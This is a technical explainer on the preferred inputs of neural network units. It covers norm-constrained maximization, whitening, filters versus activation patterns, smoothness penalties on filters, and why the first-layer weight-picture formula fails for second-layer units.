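Suppose each pixel can take any value between −1 and 1, regardless of the other pixels. We can then maximize each term wⱼxⱼ separately by setting xⱼ to 1 where the weight is positive and to −1 where it is negative. This gives (1, −1), with a pre-activation of 7. The picture contains only the signs of the weights, so a pixel with a weight of 0.01 becomes as bright as one with a weight of 3. If a pixel has zero weight, it can take any value in the range, so more than one input reaches the maximum.

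If the absolute values of the pixels can sum to at most 1, a larger value for one pixel leaves less for the others, and the best input puts the whole amount on the pixel with the largest weight in absolute value. The pre-activation can't exceed 4(|x₁| + |x₂|), which is at most 4, and (0, −1) reaches 4. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) also covers ties, where several weights share the largest absolute value and any mixture of the corresponding one-pixel inputs is optimal. With weights (4, −4), for example, (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.5, −0.5) all give 4.

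Stored images often have pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Within these limits, the best input is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative, which gives (1, 0). The second pixel's weight is larger in magnitude, but the pixel would also be black if its weight were −0.01.

| Limit | Shape of the allowed set | Preferred input | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 1 | disc | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
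| Every pixel between −1 and 1 | square | (1, −1) | 7 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | diamond | (0, −1) | 4 |
| Every pixel between 0 and 1 | smaller square | (1, 0) | 3 |

The pre-activations in the table aren't comparable, because the limits allow inputs of different lengths. Scaled down to length 1, the sign pattern (1, −1) gives 4.95, almost as much as the maximum of 5 at that length. The gap is wider for larger images. For 100 weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the sign pattern typically reaches about 80% of the maximum at the same length, and the best single pixel reaches about 27%.

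The preferred input depends on the shape of the allowed set because it is the last point of the set that the line 3x₁ − 4x₂ = c touches as c increases. A disc has no corners, so a small change in the weights moves that point slightly. On a square, the last point is usually a corner, and it stays the same until one of the weights changes sign.

The pattern also depends on the limit's shape as the limit grows. McCormick writes in *Deep Learning Tutorial* that, without any constraint, the best input's entries are all plus or minus infinity, according to the signs of the weights. A growing square leads to that sign pattern, whereas a growing disc keeps the pattern (0.6, −0.8) at every size.

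### The general rule

Let N(x) be any norm, meaning a measure of size that is zero only for the zero vector, scales with the vector and obeys the triangle inequality. Its dual norm D(w) is the largest value of w·x over all x with N(x) ≤ 1. *Online Learning* (2019) notes that this definition immediately implies

w·x ≤ D(w) N(x)

This generalizes the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality by using two measures of size instead of one. Under the limit N(x) ≤ 1, the preferred inputs are the allowed inputs for which w·x equals D(w).

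Euclidean length is its own dual, so it appears twice in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The largest absolute entry and the sum of absolute entries are duals of each other. In the table, the maximum is therefore the sum of the absolute weights, 7, when the limit is on the input's largest absolute entry, and the largest absolute weight, 4, when the limit is on the sum of the input's absolute entries. Limiting each entry to between 0 and 1 doesn't correspond to a norm, because it allows (1, 0) but not (−1, 0). The maximum under that limit is the sum of the positive weights.

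The three norms in the table belong to a family, the p-norms, which raise the absolute entries to the power p, add them up and take the pth root. Euclidean length has p = 2, the sum of absolute values has p = 1, and the largest absolute entry is the limit as p grows. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, give a closed form for every p between 1 and infinity. They minimize w·x, so we reverse the sign:

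xⱼ = sign(wⱼ) |wⱼ|^(q−1) / (|w₁|^q + |w₂|^q + …)^(1/p), where q = p/(p − 1)

For p = 4 this gives about (0.80, −0.88), which lies between the Euclidean answer and the sign pattern. The strength of each pixel is proportional to |wⱼ|^(q−1), which is proportional to |wⱼ| for all weights only if q = 2, and therefore p = 2. Euclidean length is thus the only norm in this family for which the preferred input is always a scaled copy of the weights. The preferred input is no harder to compute under the other limits, since Combettes and Pokutta count a number of operations proportional to the number of pixels for all of these norms.

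### A brightness cap together with a length limit

A display limits each pixel to values between its darkest and brightest, and an experimenter may also want to limit the image's length as a vector. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* treats these as separate constraints, a box for pixel luminance and a sphere for energy. We can combine them with the penalty from the earlier derivation.

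Suppose every pixel must lie between −1 and 1 and the length can be at most r. For a fixed positive μ, the expression w·x − μ‖x‖² splits into one parabola per pixel, wⱼxⱼ − μxⱼ², with its peak at wⱼ/(2μ). If the peak lies outside the permitted range, the best allowed value is the nearer end of the range. With s = 1/(2μ), the result is

xⱼ = swⱼ, cut off at −1 and 1

We then choose s so that the x maximizing the penalized expression has length exactly r. This x also solves the original problem. Any other allowed input has length at most r, so its penalty is no larger than that of x. If its pre-activation were higher, the penalized expression would be larger at that input than at x, which is impossible because x maximizes it.

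In the example, no pixel exceeds the cap while r is at most 1.25, and the preferred input is r(0.6, −0.8). At r = 1.3 that formula would give (0.78, −1.04), so the second pixel stays at −1 and the first grows until the input has length 1.3, giving (0.83, −1). From r = √2 onwards the preferred input is (1, −1), and raising the length limit further has no effect. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, we cut off swⱼ at 0 and 1, so every pixel with a negative weight is black. Only s has no explicit expression, but we can find it by sorting the weights by size or by searching over values of s.

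### Pixels that vary by different amounts

Under Euclidean length, a change of 1 counts equally in every pixel. In a dataset, some pixels may vary much more than others, and neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ are the variances of the pixels, and its other entries measure how each pair varies together. If the average input is zero and Σ has an inverse, we can require xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ 1 instead of ‖x‖² ≤ 1. For example, if Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the allowed set is the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1, which is twice as wide as it is tall.

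A change of variables turns the ellipse back into a disc. Let y = Σ^(−1/2)x, so that ‖y‖² = xᵀΣ⁻¹x and w·x = (Σ^(1/2)w)·y. By the ordinary formula, the best y is Σ^(1/2)w divided by its length, √(wᵀΣw). Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) to return to x gives

x = Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

*Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization* (Yang and Lai, 2026) gives the equivalent closed form for any ellipsoidal norm. In the example, Σw = (12, −4) and wᵀΣw = 52, so the preferred input is about (1.66, −0.55) and its pre-activation is about 7.21. The first pixel now has the larger magnitude despite its smaller weight, because the limit lets it vary more.

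Correlations can even reverse the sign of a pixel in the preferred input. If both pixels have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the preferred input is about (−0.33, −0.71), so the first pixel is negative although its weight is positive. Under this limit, inputs whose pixels differ strongly count as very large, so the normalized weight vector, (0.6, −0.8), must be scaled down by more than two thirds to meet the limit. The scaled vector gives a pre-activation of 1.60, compared with 1.84 for the preferred input.

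### Whitened images

The pictures in the lecture notes come from an autoencoder that Ng trained on whitened natural images. Whitening is a preprocessing step that makes adjacent pixels less correlated, and full whitening also gives every pixel the same variance. McCormick (2014) describes ZCA whitening, the version used in a related Stanford exercise. It replaces each image patch x with T(x − m), where m is the average patch and T is a matrix that we can take to be Σ^(−1/2).

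The unit's weights now apply to whitened pixels. We can map either the weights or the preferred input back to ordinary pixels.

To map the weights back, we rewrite the pre-activation. Since T is symmetric,

w·T(x − m) = (Tw)·(x − m)

so Tw is the unit's weight vector on ordinary pixels. To map the preferred input back, we start from w/‖w‖, the whitened input that the unit prefers, and solve T(x − m) = w/‖w‖:

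x = m + T⁻¹w/‖w‖

The two pictures are the weights multiplied by T and the weights multiplied by T⁻¹. When Σ = diag(4, 1), T halves the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged.

| Picture | Formula | Example | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on whitened pixels | w | (3, −4) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Weights mapped back | Tw | (1.5, −4) | (0.35, −0.94) |
| Preferred input mapped back, minus m | T⁻¹w/‖w‖ | (1.2, −0.8) | (0.83, −0.55) |

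Both mapped-back pictures are correct, but for different limits. If we limit the Euclidean length of the departure from the average patch in ordinary pixels, the best departure is Tw, scaled to length 1. If we limit its length after whitening, the best departure is T⁻¹w/‖w‖. The covariance formula gives the second answer when we use Tw as the weight vector, because ΣTw = T⁻¹w. The two pictures show the same pattern only if Σw is a multiple of w.

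Ng's formula uses the weights on whitened pixels directly, so those pictures show edges in whitened images. A copy of code for another Stanford exercise, posted in *Deep Learning 9_深度学习UFLDL教程*, multiplies the weights w by the whitening matrix T and displays the result, Tw.

Some whitening steps also discard information, and then T has no inverse. Berkes and Wiskott reduced patches of 256 pixels to 50 numbers, so many different patches produced the same whitened input. They mapped their functions back to pixel space before analysing them, so they didn't have to choose among those patches.

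In natural images, coarse patterns vary more than fine ones. T therefore weakens coarse patterns relative to fine ones, and T⁻¹ does the opposite. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw a related effect in *Feature Visualization* (2017) when they searched for the preferred inputs of deeper units. For a small step, the gradient takes the place of w, so the measure of distance determines which direction is steepest. They compared the steepest directions for the same objective under three measures of distance. Measuring distance in a decorrelated space gave less fine detail than Euclidean distance, while using the largest pixel change gave more. This fits the formulas, since Σ amplifies coarse patterns and taking signs turns gradual changes into hard edges. They changed only the steps of the search, not the set of allowed images.

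The same mathematics appears in network training. *OmniOpt* (2026), a paper on optimizers, derives the normalized gradient by limiting the Euclidean length of the update, and the signs of the gradient by limiting the update's largest entry.

### Fixed energy and fixed contrast

The fixed-energy limit on stimuli comes from Stork and Levinson's 1982 paper in *Science*. Berkes and Wiskott note in a footnote that physiologists sometimes fix a stimulus's contrast instead, which can change the best stimulus.

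Their example is a sine grating, a pattern of smoothly alternating light and dark stripes. At fixed contrast, we can extend the grating across the whole screen without making the stripes fainter. If we instead fix the energy, which is the sum of the squared pixel values, the stripes must become fainter as the grating grows, so a grating with four times the area must have half the amplitude.

Suppose a first-layer unit's weights form a grating in one patch of the image and are zero elsewhere. Extending the stimulus from that patch to four times its area leaves the pre-activation unchanged at fixed contrast but halves it at fixed energy. The best stimulus therefore shows the size of the patch when energy is fixed. It doesn't when contrast is fixed, because the surroundings then make no difference, as with the zero-weight pixels under a brightness cap.

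This comparison treats contrast as the largest departure from mean grey. Berkes and Wiskott say that the surface of constant contrast is unbounded, which makes the constraint harder to handle analytically. The surface is unbounded if contrast is a ratio, such as the difference between the lightest and darkest points divided by their sum, because multiplying every brightness by ten leaves the ratio unchanged.

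Fixing the input's energy also lets researchers infer a first-layer unit's normalized weights from its preferred input. *The Search for Optimal Visual Stimuli* describes a 1983 study in which Watson, Barlow and Robson measured how visible different patterns were to people, using the energy of the contrast signal at the threshold of visibility rather than the contrast itself. Under simple assumptions, the pattern that people detect with the least energy estimates the receptive field of the visual system's most efficient detector. This holds for a linear unit because, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the pattern that needs the least energy to reach a given pre-activation is proportional to w. If we capped the largest pixel value instead, the best pattern would give us only the signs of the weights.

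### Real inputs have no fixed length

McCormick objects that real inputs have no fixed length, so a high-contrast image that matches the weights poorly can produce a stronger response than a low-contrast image that matches them well. This is correct, and it is one reason to fix the norm. For w = (3, −4), the input (0.3, −0.4) points in the same direction as w and gives a response of 2.5, while (2, 0) is 53 degrees off and gives 6. McCormick admits having no strong answer for why the picture of the weights is still meaningful.

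The formula ranks patterns of equal strength, ‖x‖. Because w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, a pattern 60 degrees away from w needs twice the strength of w/‖w‖ to produce the same pre-activation, and a pattern at 90 degrees can't produce it at any strength. The formula doesn't determine which image in a dataset will score highest, since that also depends on how strong the images are.

Some studies vary an input's pattern and strength separately. *Locomotion optimizes sensory representations through a computational principle*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, uses each model neuron's receptive field as its optimal stimulus, then multiplies that pattern by factors from 5 to 500 to see how the response changes with contrast.

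Whitening doesn't give individual images the same length, though McCormick suspects it may make the formula apply by making all inputs high in contrast. Halving a patch's difference from the average patch also halves its whitened version. Whitening equalizes the variance in different directions, so no pattern has an advantage merely because it tends to be stronger across the dataset. To meet the fixed-length condition, we would have to divide each input by its own length.

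Like Erhan and colleagues, Berkes and Wiskott usually set the limit to the average norm of their inputs, so that the optimal stimulus has a typical strength. They warn that its pattern may still be atypical, and that other stimuli may drive the function more often. One sign of this is that the function's output at the optimal stimulus lies far outside its normal range.

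## What does a picture of first-layer weights tell you, and what can it hide?

A first-layer unit's output for an input x is f(‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ + b), where θ is the angle between x and w. The picture of w/‖w‖ shows the direction of w. Anyone who also knows the length of w, the bias b and the activation function f can calculate the unit's response to any image. An optimal stimulus doesn't fully determine the quadratic functions that Berkes and Wiskott studied, so they also had to measure how the output changes around that stimulus.

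The picture also tells us which changes to an image make no difference to the unit, namely adding patterns at right angles to w.

The picture alone shows little about how strongly the unit responds. A unit with w = (3, −4) and b = 1 has the same picture, (0.6, −0.8), as a unit with w = (0.03, −0.04) and b = −1. With a sigmoid and inputs of length at most 1, the first unit's output ranges from 0.02 to 0.998, and the second's from 0.26 to 0.28. With a ReLU, the second unit outputs 0 for all of these inputs.

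### Edges, strokes and shades of grey

Ng displays 100 of these pictures, one per hidden unit, and describes them as edges at different positions and orientations. According to Erhan and colleagues, first-layer filters trained on handwritten digits often look like pen strokes. Networks trained on natural images often have Gabor filters, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that fade away from the centre.

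A ten-by-ten filter with weights of 0.1 in the left five columns and −0.1 in the right five illustrates what "edge detector" means in numbers. Its weight vector has length 1, and an image identical to it gives w·x = 1. Moving the edge in the image one column sideways lowers this to 0.8, and moving it two columns lowers it to 0.6. A horizontal edge gives 0, as does a uniform patch of any brightness. Swapping light and dark in the matching image gives −1. "Detector" is a loose word for this, because a response of 0.6 can come from a full-strength edge two columns out of place or from a correctly placed edge at 60% strength.

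Showing weights as an image requires a rule for converting them to brightness, because weights can be negative and brightness can't. Erhan and colleagues show negative values as black, zero as grey and positive values as white. For their own pictures, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, divide every value by twice the largest absolute value, then add ½. This formula converts the weights (3, −4) to 0.875 and 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

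The weights (0.03, −0.04) become the same two shades. Scaling each picture separately therefore hides the length of w even if we never divide by it, and a unit with tiny random weights can look as crisp as the strongest unit in the layer. Using one scale for the whole layer keeps the difference visible, but weak filters fade to an almost uniform grey. Within one picture, a single large weight similarly pushes the smaller ones towards grey. If the weights are (10, 1, −1), the last two become 0.55 and 0.45, so it is hard to see that they have opposite signs.

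Some software instead stretches each picture so that the smallest weight is black and the largest is white. Grey then no longer means zero. The weights (4, 3, 2) would appear as white, grey and black, and a reader who assumes grey means zero would wrongly conclude that the third pixel inhibits the unit.

### Preferred inputs that no dataset contains

Images of digits usually have pixels between 0 and 1, so none of them can match a filter that has negative weights. If the positive and negative weights contribute equally to the filter's squared length, the best non-negative image of length 1 reaches only about 71% of the maximum w·x for any input of that length. Erhan and colleagues did not restrict their preferred inputs to the data's pixel range. They tried this restriction for digits and got worse results, and they argued that a picture meant to look like a filter may not need to be a valid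 image.

Berkes and Wiskott warn that optimal stimuli can be atypical, and they cite a physiological study that reported a similar effect when comparing neurons' responses to natural images and to artificial gratings. They conclude that describing a neuron or a nonlinear function by its optimal stimulus is "at least incomplete", though still "extremely informative in practice". An unrealistic preferred input is less of a problem for a first-layer unit with a monotone activation function, because the same w also ranks all the realistic images.

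### Weights that cancel noise

A correct ranking still doesn't tell us why a pixel has the weight it has. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difficulty with two channels of a brain recording. One channel picks up the signal of interest s together with a distractor d, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the distractor:

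x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. If s = 2 and d = 5, then x₁ is 7, x₂ is 5, and the output is 2. Both channels get equally large weights, although x₂ contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that should have been removed.

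The unit's preferred input here is (0.71, −0.71), which corresponds to a signal of 1.41 and a distractor of −0.71. Without a distractor, an input of length 1 can contain a signal of at most 1. A negative distractor cancels part of the signal in x₁, so a larger signal fits within the same length. The preferred input therefore combines a strong signal with a strong heartbeat of opposite sign, even if the two are unrelated in the recordings.

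A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another example from the same paper, two classes have average readings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so their averages differ only in x₁. The noise has variance 1.02 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂, with covariance −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The noise in the two channels tends to have opposite signs, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the gap between the class averages at 3. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂.

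These weights are larger when a channel measures the distractor with less noise. Suppose x₂ in the heartbeat example also has its own noise. If that noise has the same variance as the distractor, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.5). If it has nine times the variance, they are proportional to (1, −0.1), and the picture shows the signal's location almost correctly.

Later papers call a channel like x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of image benchmarks, gives the example of background areas that capture the general lighting in a photograph. A unit could have large weights on such an area only because subtracting its brightness makes the rest of the image easier to compare across photographs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives weather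 and objects that block the view as further examples.

The weights alone don't show which case we are looking at. The same paper points out that weights which cancel noise in one dataset would combine separate pieces of information about the target in a dataset with independent channels. Methods that explain a model's individual predictions have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses it in a two-channel example like the one above, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly on synthetic data that contained suppressors.

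### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy in the 2013 paper is to compute a second vector. They call w the extraction filter, and they define an activation pattern, which for a single unit is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of w gives the change in the pre-activation when one channel rises by 1 and the others stay fixed. Each entry of a gives how much a channel tends to rise, across the data, when the pre-activation rises by 1. In the heartbeat example a is (1, 0) if signal and heartbeat are uncorrelated, and in the two-class example it is proportional to (1, 0), so both patterns correctly leave out x₂. The pattern also points in the same direction as the preferred input under the covariance limit.

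Neuroscientists now use this conversion often enough that software packages include it. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to the weights of a decoder for magnetic brain recordings before comparing brain regions.

The filter and the pattern look the same when Σw is a multiple of w, which full whitening guarantees. So to the extent that Ng's patches were fully whitened, his pictures show both the filters and the patterns, but only for whitened pixels.

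Kindermans and colleagues applied the argument to neural networks. They start from the same two-channel example and note that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If the distractor enters the channels in the proportions (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), the weights that cancel it change from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5), although the signal still enters only through x₁. No choice of weights cancels noise that is equally strong in every channel and uncorrelated between channels. With such noise in place of the distractor, the shortest weight vector that recovers the signal points along the signal's own pattern, so a picture of the weights shows that pattern.

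Kindermans and colleagues tested which situation is closer to that of a real network, using VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they used a candidate direction to estimate the part of the input that carries the unit's output, then subtracted that part from the input. If the direction is good, a linear function of the remainder should predict the output poorly, so they measured how well it did.

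In the first layer, the weight vector removed some of this information, which, according to the paper, suggests that filters there resemble patterns. In higher layers, it removed little more than a random direction did. Directions computed from the data removed far more throughout the network. These results give moderate support to relying on pictures of first-layer weights, but they come from one network. Since the weight vector removed only some of the information, many first-layer weights could still be there to cancel noise.

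For a ReLU unit, one pattern may not be enough, because its weights only have to cancel the distractors in inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute one pattern from those inputs and another from the rest. The split made little difference in all but one of the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It helped more in the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

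They also combined the patterns of many units into PatternNet, a method for whole networks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that PatternNet has shown weaknesses on non-linear tasks in the XAI-TRIS benchmark. Their alternative approximates the model near one input with a linear function and computes a pattern from nearby data. This gives a separate picture for each input, whereas a first-layer unit has one weight vector for all inputs.

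### Unpromising filters

Judging a network by whether its first-layer filters look clean can be misleading. Erhan and colleagues trained a deep belief network, which learns one layer at a time, on patches of natural images. Its first-layer filters lacked the tidy, localized look of Gabor filters. But when the researchers searched for the preferred inputs of second-layer units, they found a mixture of Gabor-like patterns and gratings. They admit that they might have dismissed the model if they had seen only the first layer.

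The next layer can add two messy filters to get a clean edge if their messy parts cancel. The filters also depended on how Erhan and colleagues selected their networks. They chose the model with the lowest reconstruction error, and in their experiments this was never a version with Gabor-like filters, although other researchers had obtained such filters from the same kind of model. Erhan and colleagues suspect that the learning rate alone can change what kind of filters appear.

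### Training a network to have smooth filters

Paria and colleagues took the opposite view and treated noisy filters as something to correct. Their training penalty measures how much each pixel of a filter differs from its neighbours. It slides this grid of numbers, a Laplacian kernel, across the picture of the weights:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 8 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

At each pixel, the result is eight times the weight there minus the sum of the eight surrounding weights, with weights beyond the border counted as zero. A unit's penalty is the sum of the squares of these results. For ten-by-ten filters of length 1, the penalty is about 3.9 for a uniform filter, 11 for the vertical edge described earlier, 71 on average for random noise, and 72 for a single bright pixel away from the border.

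The formula w/‖w‖ motivates the penalty, but Paria and colleagues apply the penalty to w itself. Halving all of a unit's weights therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the preferred input. This means the penalty favours smooth weights but also small ones, much like the standard L2 penalty on the sum of squared weights. In their loss function, it replaces L2 in the first layer, while L2 still applies to the later layers. They also tried a variant that sums absolute values instead of squares.

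They tested both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Network | Penalties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 98.61% |
| | L2 | 98.75% |
| | L2 and smoothness (squares) | 98.81% |
| | smoothness (absolute values) | 98.39% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 99.21% |
| | L2 | 99.16% |
| | smoothness (squares) | 99.27% |
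| | smoothness (absolute values) | 99.29% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | none | 80.49% |
| | L2 and smoothness, four settings | 81.91% to 82.18% |

The gain is largest on CIFAR-10. But every network with the smoothness penalty also had L2, and there is no result for L2 alone, so we can't tell which of the two produced the improvement. In the convolutional networks, Paria and colleagues moved the penalty to the first fully connected layer after the last convolution. That layer's weights apply to the outputs of earlier units, so they are not a picture of the input.

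The fully connected MNIST network is therefore the only one in which the penalty smoothed actual pictures of preferred inputs. Adding the penalty to L2 raised the accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, or six images in MNIST's standard test set of 10,000. Paria and colleagues report a single accuracy for each setting, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs.

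## Why does the formula fail at the second layer?

The formula w/‖w‖ works for a first-layer unit because the gradient of its pre-activation is w at every input. A second-layer unit's gradient changes with the input, so there is no single vector to normalize.

Paria and colleagues attributed the failure to the non-linearity of the activation function. The relevant non-linearity is the first layer's. Without it, the second-layer pre-activation would be a linear function of the image with weight vector v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …, and the formula would hold for that vector.

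### Preferred activations with no input, or with many

Let h be the list of first-layer outputs, and let v and c be the second-layer unit's weights and bias, so that its pre-activation is v·h + c. The first-layer formula gives v/‖v‖ as the unit's preferred value of h, but there may be no image that produces it.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so no image can make the first layer output v/‖v‖ if the second-layer unit's weight vector v has a negative entry. This can also happen when every weight in v is positive. Suppose two first-layer ReLU units have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no biases. The first is on only when x₁ is positive and the second only when x₁ is negative, so they are never on together. For a second-layer unit with v = (1, 1), the formula would give (0.71, 0.71) as the preferred input, but no image produces those outputs. If the first layer has more units than the image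 has pixels, most lists of outputs can't be produced by any image. For example, the outputs of three units that read two pixels form a surface in three-dimensional space, and most points in the space aren't on it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a similar result for language models, where almost surely no prompt produces activations that were altered by hand.

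In other cases, many images produce the same list. If 50 units take the same 100 pixels as input, the patterns at right angles to all 50 weight vectors span at least 50 dimensions, and adding any of these patterns to the image changes none of the outputs.

A ReLU layer can lose information even when it has more units than the image has pixels, as *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) illustrates with three units that read two numbers. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, explains why. While the same units stay on, the layer is linear and only those units carry information about the input. If there are fewer of them than pixels, we can change the image slightly without changing any output. Xie also worked out how wide a layer with random weights and no biases must be for every input to produce a different list of outputs. For large layers, the threshold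 is between 4 and 7 units per input number, and numerical estimates put it near 6.7, or about 670 units for a ten-by-ten image. With carefully chosen weights, two units per input number are enough. One can output ReLU(xⱼ) and the other ReLU(−xⱼ), and subtracting the second from the first gives xⱼ.

Even an image that produces h = v/‖v‖ need not be the preferred input, because we limit the length of the image, not the length of h. The values of h that allowed images can produce form a bent, lopsided shape instead of a ball. The preferred input is an image whose h lies farthest in the direction of v within that shape.

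### A condition with the unknown on both sides

Write f(x) for the second-layer unit's pre-activation and suppose that it is highest at some input x of length 1. If the gradient there is not zero, it must point straight outwards, along x. Otherwise we could raise f by sliding x along the sphere or by making it shorter. Therefore

x = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖

*Regularized Consensus PCA* (2015), a statistics paper, uses a Lagrange multiplier to derive the same condition for convex functions. For a first-layer unit, the right-hand side is w/‖w‖ for every x, so the condition gives the preferred input directly. For a second-layer unit, x appears on both sides, so we would need to know the preferred input to calculate the gradient that determines it.

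Erhan and colleagues write out the gradient for a first layer of sigmoid units. As a sum over those units, it is

∇f(x) = v₁s₁(1 − s₁)w₁ + v₂s₂(1 − s₂)w₂ + …

where sₖ is the output of first-layer unit k. The factor sₖ(1 − sₖ) is the slope of the sigmoid, and it determines how much each filter contributes. It is 0.25 when the unit's pre-activation is 0 but only about 0.018 when the pre-activation is 4 or −4. A different image therefore mixes the same filters in different proportions.

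A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the gradient is simpler:

∇f(x) = the sum of vₖwₖ over the units k that are on at x

These units are the active set. A linear region is a part of input space where the active set doesn't change. The gradient is constant within each region and usually jumps at the border to the next.

We can look for a solution by putting a guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess and repeating. Journée, Nesterov, Richtárik and Sepulchre studied this iteration in *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis* (2008). If f is convex, no step lowers its value. A second-layer pre-activation is convex if the first layer consists of ReLU units and none of the connections v₁, v₂, … is negative.

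*A Generalization of Principal Component Analysis* (2019) applies the iteration to a sum of convex functions of dot products. This sum has the same form as such a unit, but with data vectors in place of filters. According to the paper, the iteration may miss the global maximum because there can be several local maxima. All of them satisfy the condition, so an input that satisfies it may not be the best one.

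### An example with two filters

Take two first-layer ReLU units without biases, A with weights (4, 0) and B with weights (−3, 1), and a second-layer unit that adds their outputs:

f(x) = ReLU(4x₁) + ReLU(−3x₁ + x₂)

There are four possible active sets, each with its own linear region.

| Units on | Region | f(x) | Gradient | Scaled to length 1 | In the same region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 3x₁ | 4x₁ | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
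| B | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 3x₁ | −3x₁ + x₂ | (−3, 1) | (−0.95, 0.32) | yes |
| A and B | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 3x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | no |
| neither | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 3x₁ | 0 | (0, 0) | undefined | – |

An input satisfies the condition only if it equals the scaled gradient of its own region. Two inputs do this, (1, 0) and (−0.95, 0.32). The first gives the global maximum, f = 4, and the second gives a local maximum, f = 3.16. The scaled gradient (0.71, 0.71) fails because B is off there, making the gradient (4, 0) instead of (1, 1).

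If we start gradient ascent at a random point on the unit circle and take small steps, the result depends on where we start. The right half of the circle, which is 50% of starting points, leads to (1, 0). Another 45% lead to (−0.95, 0.32). The remaining 5% lie in the wedge where both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the search stalls. The iteration splits the circle in the same way but moves faster. From (0.2, 0.98), where f is 1.18, it goes to (0.71, 0.71) and then to (1, 0), with f rising to 2.83 and then 4.

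Applying the formula to the second-layer weights, v = (1, 1), selects equal outputs from A and B, which is a poor choice here. The allowed input with the largest equal outputs is (0.14, 0.99), where each unit outputs 0.57 and f is only 1.13. This input is close to (0, 1), the lowest point between the two peaks, where f is 1. Balancing A and B lowers one output more than it raises the other because their filters point in nearly opposite directions.

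The preferred input can also jump when the weights change slightly. If we reduce A's weights from (4, 0) towards (3, 0), the peak at (1, 0) gets lower, and once it falls below 3.16 the preferred input switches to (−0.95, 0.32). An expression that varies continuously with the weights, as w/‖w‖ does when w isn't zero, therefore can't give the preferred input of every second-layer unit. A formula that compares candidates, like the one for maxout units, can jump in this way, and here it would only have to compare two peaks. In large layers, there can be too many active sets for such comparisons to be practical.

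Negative connections create another complication, because the maximum can lie on the border between two linear regions. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₂)

The preferred input is (1, 0), where f is 1. Just above it the gradient is (1, −1), and just below it the gradient is (1, 1). Following either gradient moves the input back towards the border between the two regions, where the gradient doesn't exist. Checking the condition only inside each region would miss this maximum.

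The examples show that local maxima can exist, but not how often they cause problems in trained networks. Erhan and colleagues were surprised to find that, for most of the third-layer units they examined, nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. With larger image patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer led to the same pattern.

### Adding up the filters

We can avoid the search by ignoring the first layer's activation functions. We multiply each first-layer filter by its connection weight to the second-layer unit and add the results to get the picture v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, used this approximation for a network trained on 14-by-14 patches of natural images. Its 400 first-layer filters looked like edges. Most connections to the second layer were very weak, so each picture consisted mainly of a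 few edges. Some pictures showed edges lined up into a contour, and others showed corners or junctions.

Lee and colleagues also checked the pictures against the units' responses. They showed the network pairs of lines meeting at different angles and recorded which pair each unit responded to most. In the four units they present as typical, the best pair lined up with the filters with the strongest connections. This is good evidence that the pictures were informative, but the test compared only angles and could not show whether another kind of image would have activated the units more.

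*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) used weighted sums to picture the units of a network whose filters apply at every position in an image. Many of the network's second-layer units responded to contours, corners and surface boundaries. According to Erhan and colleagues, the paper extended the method to the third layer by adding up the second-layer pictures.

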